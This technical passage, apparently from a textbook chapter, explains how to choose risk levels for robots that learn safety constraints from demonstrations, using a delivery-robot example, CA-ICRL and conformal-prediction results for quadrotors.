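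On the other hand, a warning sign is a good reason to stop using a shortcut. If a robot's estimated chance of breaking a rule were 40% after it detected the sign, the people affected might not accept a 10% average over all trips as a justification for continuing. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) calls the principle of not changing a plan "rather vague" because it doesn't specify which criterion should apply after new information arrives.

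That criterion matters because a policy can be time consistent under a bad one. For any policy that no alternative is certain to beat, Shapiro and Li construct later risk measures under which the policy is time consistent. Their method compares the policy with each alternative only in cases where the policy does at least as well. Applied to the shortcut, it would ignore the cases in which the shortcut is forbidden, so entering despite the sign would look like the right choice.

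The better response depends on what the limit is meant to protect. If a company is answerable for the share of its trips that have violations, the 10% limit needs to hold only on average, and the robot can commit to its plan or carry the remaining risk. If the robot must never knowingly take more than a 10% risk, the limit has to hold after every observation. The planner can impose this stricter requirement from the start, so that the first plan already includes the detour and the robot never has to abandon that plan.

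The designer must then specify when the limit applies. Suppose the robot learns whether the shortcut is forbidden only after entering it. If the 10% limit also applied at that point, the robot could enter only if the shortcut were allowed under every hypothesis, and the chance constraint would become worst-case planning.

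## How the chosen risk level changes behaviour

Someone has to choose the value of a risk limit, whether it applies once or after every observation. In the delivery example, a robot with a hard constraint waits for the escort if the risk level ε is below 0.02, and the trip takes 60 minutes. It takes C (25 minutes) if ε is at least 0.02 but below 0.10, B (14 minutes) if ε is at least 0.10 but below 0.30, and A (10 minutes) if ε is 0.30 or higher.

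### The implied price of a violation

Each step along this curve switches to a faster but riskier route. Dividing the minutes saved by the added probability of a violation gives the penalty for a violation, in minutes, at which the two routes are equally good.

| Change of route | Minutes saved | Added risk | Implied price (minutes per violation) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escort to C | 35 | 0.02 | 1,750 |
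| C to B | 11 | 0.08 | 137.5 |
| B to A | 4 | 0.20 | 20 |

A designer who allows no risk accepts 35 minutes of delay to remove a 2% chance of a violation. That makes sense only if avoiding one violation is worth at least 1,750 minutes of delay, or about 29 hours. A designer who allows a 30% risk values avoiding a violation at no more than 20 minutes. However, the risk limit rarely implies one exact value. With ε = 0.05 the robot takes C, which is consistent with any fine in the range found earlier, from 137.5 to 1,750 minutes.

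As with credible sets, the robot's behaviour changes in jumps. Raising ε from 0.02 to 0.09 leaves it on route C, but raising it to 0.10 moves it to a route with five times the actual risk. A designer who tried only 0.03 and 0.08 would conclude that the setting didn't matter. Near an obstacle with an uncertain edge, raising ε would let the robot pass gradually closer, but its path would still jump once the limit allowed it through a doorway on the other side.

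For a single trip, randomizing can achieve risk levels between those of the available options. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between C and the escort, its risk is 1% and its average time is 42.5 minutes. Repeating the toss every day in the same building raises the risk to almost 2%, because the robot will sooner or later take C.

A limit on CVaR has two settings, the budget and the tail share q. With a budget of 3, the robot takes A if q is at least 0.16 and B at any smaller q, so it never waits for the escort. With a budget of 1, it takes A if q is at least 0.76, takes B if q is between 0.30 and 0.76, and waits if q is below 0.30. A 10% tail therefore leads the robot to take B with a budget of 3 but to wait with a budget of 1, so the tail share alone doesn't determine how cautious it is.

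### Why a small loosening can save most of the delay

Raising the risk limit from zero to 2% saves 35 of the 50 minutes between the slowest and fastest options, with one-fifteenth of the risk that the fastest option adds. Once the limit is above zero, the planner can start to ignore the hypotheses that add the most time relative to their probability.

Large savings near a risk limit of zero are common but not guaranteed. If H4 had a probability of 0.25, the robot would still need the escort at any limit below 0.25. The time saved per unit of added risk also doesn't have to fall with every step. Suppose route C took 55 minutes. Moving from the escort to C would then save 5 minutes, or 250 minutes per additional expected violation, and moving from C to B would save another 41 minutes, or 512.5 minutes per additional expected violation. A 5% chance constraint would still select C, but no fixed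 penalty per violation would, because B is better than C when the penalty is below 512.5 minutes and the escort is better than C when it is above 250.

The loss from protection is usually called the price of robustness, after Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They studied linear constraints with many uncertain coefficients and let the planner choose Γ, the number of coefficients that may take their worst values at the same time. At Γ = 0 there is no protection, and when Γ equals the number of coefficients, n, the plan is safe in every case. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). With 100 coefficients, setting Γ to 25 limits this probability to about 4.4%. If each error can use up one unit of a resource, the planner then has to reserve 25 units instead of the 100 needed for full protection.

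This reduction depends on independence, which inferred constraints often lack. If a single hypothesis with a probability of 10% makes all 100 coefficients bad together, preparing for 99 of them still leaves a 10% risk. In the delivery example, a fully protected robot takes 50 minutes longer than one that considers only H1, and it can reduce this extra time only by accepting the risk that a particular hypothesis is true.

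### Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning

CA-ICRL, a method by Subramanian and colleagues, applies the user's confidence level while it learns the constraint. It represents each path's feasibility with a Beta distribution and rates the path by a low quantile of that distribution. Subramanian and colleagues describe feasibility as the fraction of people who would judge the path safe. The constraint cost is one minus the quantile. A higher confidence level selects a lower quantile, which raises the constraint cost of every doubtful path.

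A neural network finds the distribution for a path by comparing the path with each expert demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction of a vote to "feasible" and a fraction to "infeasible". The two totals, plus one each, are the parameters of the Beta distribution. The table gives the estimated feasibility of a path that closely resembles some of the demonstrations, assuming each of those adds one full vote for "feasible" and there are no votes for "infeasible".

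| Similar demonstrations | 30% confidence | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% lowers the estimate by 0.30 with four similar demonstrations, but by less than 0.09 with twenty, so being more cautious changes the estimate less when there are more data.

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy under the current constraint, using a primal-dual method. The second adjusts the network to make the expert's demonstrations more probable, using the chosen quantile as their feasibility. Earlier Bayesian methods instead used the average feasibility, which hardly changes with the number of demonstrations.

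The user can also state how much reward the policy must earn. If the policy falls short, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations, and the user collects more and trains again. Liu and colleagues present this as a way to decide when to stop collecting. However, a policy may also fall short because the required reward is unattainable under the true constraint. If the best policy under that constraint earns 1,500 and the user requires 1,800, the method will keep reporting too few demonstrations, even though more cannot help.

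Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with noisy movements and on two highway-driving tasks based on recordings of real drivers. One driving task had a minimum distance between cars, and the other had a speed limit. They repeated every experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% for every robot except the Biased Pendulum, a pole on a cart that earns more reward on the forbidden side. All the methods did poorly on that task, though CA-ICRL had fewer violations than the others.

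Subramanian and colleagues then varied the confidence level on the Blocked Walker, a two-legged robot that must not walk too far backwards, using 150 demonstrations and levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Violations and reward both fell as confidence rose. Since they counted reward only from runs without a violation, the more cautious robots also gave up reward they could have earned without violating the constraint. They found levels of 70% to 80% best overall, but they judged this by counting violations of the true constraint, which a user who has to infer the constraint cannot do. Javed and colleagues also relied on information such a user would lack when they chose λ for PG-BROIL.

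At a fixed confidence level of 80%, CA-ICRL achieved higher reward as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases. Raising the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the minimum number of demonstrations needed. A user who wants more reward can therefore lower the confidence level or collect more demonstrations.

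The 70% confidence level concerns whether the learned constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate measures how often the robot breaks the true constraint. Subramanian and colleagues treat a violation rate below 30% as consistent with 70% confidence, but a constraint that was too loose in all 50 runs could still produce violations on only a quarter of trips. The confidence level also applies to each path separately, so the probability that the estimates for several paths are all low enough can be below 70%.

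They also tested the network's estimates on 250 permitted and 250 forbidden paths, and the errors were smaller than an earlier Bayesian method's on four of the five robots. This tested the feasibility estimates, but not whether a constraint learned at 70% confidence is strict enough 70% of the time, which would require many tasks with different true constraints. They acknowledge that the method assumes perfect experts and a known reward, and that it cannot guarantee that the policy will obey the true constraint. Zhang and colleagues add that such methods still need to try out policies to collect data, which can be unsafe outside a simulator.

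### Nominal and observed risk

The nominal risk is the planner's calculated probability of a violation, and the observed risk is how often violations happen. Even when the posterior is right, the risk can be below the limit. For example, a robot with a 5% limit that takes route C has a risk of only 2%. If the posterior is wrong, the observed risk can exceed the limit.

Suppose a company sends robots to many buildings, and H4 is true in 8% of them instead of 2%, with H1 correspondingly less common. Robots on route C then break the constraint in 8% of buildings, four times the nominal rate, while the rate on route A rises only from 30% to 36%. The same error in the posterior therefore causes the largest relative increase in violations at strict limits, which is also where a small loosening looks most attractive. With the true frequency, the planner would have calculated that switching from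 the escort to C saves 437.5 minutes per violation, not 1,750.

A constraint missing from the list adds to the observed risk. If a constraint is missing in 3% of buildings and the robot always breaks it there, a nominal risk of 2% becomes about 4.9%, and the risk is still 3% even if the robot waits for the escort.

The planner can also invalidate a good estimate by acting on it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) found this with quadrotors in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*. In their method, a person watches a policy and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The method records the states where this happened and treats any new state close enough to one of them as suspect. It sets the distance threshold so that the suspect region contains, on average, at least 1 − ε of the policy's future errors. With 25 recorded errors and ε = 0.1, the threshold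 is the 24th smallest of the distances between each error and its nearest neighbour. The smallest ε that 25 errors can support is 1/26, or about 3.8%.

Here ε is the allowed miss rate, the share of unsafe runs that end without a warning, not a posterior probability. When the region served only to trigger warnings, the miss rates matched the theory. In one test, a person judged videos of simulated flights through a gate, and the average miss rate stayed below ε at every level tried.

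The results changed when the planner used the region as a constraint. The original policy hit unknown obstacles in 52% of runs. The table gives each method's collision rate over 50 simulated flights at ε = 0.1.

| Method | Collisions |
|---|---:|
| Original policy | 52% |
| Recovery policy guided by a learned risk estimate | 50% |
| Keep out of the suspect region | 32% |
| Pay a smaller penalty for entering it | 30% |
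| Switch to a backup when the plan enters it | 14% |

If the constraint had worked as well as the warnings, about 0.1 × 52%, or 5.2%, of flights would have ended in a collision without a warning. Keeping out of the region removed the old errors but sent the quadrotor to places where the original policy had rarely flown, and collisions concentrated at the corners of obstacles. The backup method follows the original policy until its planned path enters the region, then steers towards a recorded safe flight, so the warnings remain valid up to that point.

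A larger test ran 500 flights at each risk level. With the backup, choosing a stricter level (a lower ε) reduced collisions roughly as predicted, but with the other methods it made little difference.

The miss rate also depends on which kinds of error are in the data. Feldman and colleagues built three warning systems with ε = 0.05, using different mixes of flights from the two halves of a room. If the data contained collisions from both halves, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often later flights started in either half. If all the data came from one half, it rose steeply as flights from the other became more common. If the new errors differ from the old ones by a total variation distance D, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, the miss rate with N recorded errors is at most

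ε + (N/(N + 1)) (2D − D²)

When half of the later errors come from the missing half of the room, D is at most 0.5, and the bound with 25 recorded errors is about 77% instead of 5%.

### Choosing the level

One way to choose the level is to set a penalty for each violation, like the fixed fine discussed earlier. A penalty of 500 minutes, for example, selects C. This makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't cap the risk, and it can be unfair if the company saves the minutes and someone else suffers the violation.

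*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares algorithms by a related ratio, the percentage by which constraint cost falls for each 1% of reward given up. This ratio would be a poor guide for choosing a risk level, because a robot that cuts its cost by 5% for 1% of its reward scores 5, while one that cuts it by 90% for 30% scores only 3.

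A regulator or an employer can instead set a limit that applies whatever the robot would gain by exceeding it. This protects third parties better than a penalty does, but whoever sets the limit must specify whether it covers one building or all of them. A 2% risk per building gives an 87% chance of at least one violation across 100 buildings if the risks are independent. They must also specify whether the limit applies to the calculated or the observed violation rate, because a company can meet a limit on the calculated rate by using an overconfident posterior.

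The robot could also copy the expert's attitude to risk. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, infer the expert's risk tolerance together with the constraint. The two can be hard to separate, since an expert who keeps a metre away from a ledge may be very cautious or may know that the forbidden area starts before the ledge. The inferred tolerance also reflects the chance of bad luck the expert accepted while knowing the constraint, whereas a robot that is unsure of the constraint faces the added risk of being wrong about it.

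Calibration on held-out cases can find the setting that achieves a chosen risk target, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Feldman and colleagues' rule for their warnings is that ε should be at most η/β, where β is the share of the original policy's runs that are unsafe and η is the largest share that may be unsafe without a warning. With β = 0.52 and η = 0.05, the limit is about 0.096. A smaller ε would catch more errors but cause more false alarms.

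The risk level may have to be stricter than the target because the check for violations can fail. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives the example of a constraint that should hold for 95% of samples when there is a 1% chance that a violation goes uncaught. The planner should then aim for a violation rate slightly below 5%, and subtracting the 1% gives 4%.

Other methods calibrate a safety margin directly. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) learns a control barrier function from expert demonstrations and uses validation data to estimate the smallest sufficient margin. A smaller margin can lead to violations, while a much larger one makes the robot needlessly cautious. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a learned constraint using only held-out examples of violations, then tightens the planner's constraint to match. Both methods need information about which states are unsafe,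 but safe demonstrations alone don't provide labelled violations.

The held-out cases must also resemble later use. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates when a robot should switch to a fallback before it spills a bottle. The paper states the usual condition that calibration and test cases be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. A planner that changes its behaviour after calibration can break this condition, as Feldman and colleagues' constrained quadrotor did.

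Checking a strict limit takes a lot of data. To conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 2%, a tester needs 149 independent cases with no violations. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. Repeated trips through one building count as only one case.

A system can also adjust its risk level during training. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lowers its limit on CVaR when the observed cost exceeds the budget and raises it when the cost is below the budget. With an inferred constraint, the robot would have to rely on complaints instead of observed costs. If people failed to report some violations, the same rule would loosen the limit when it should tighten it.
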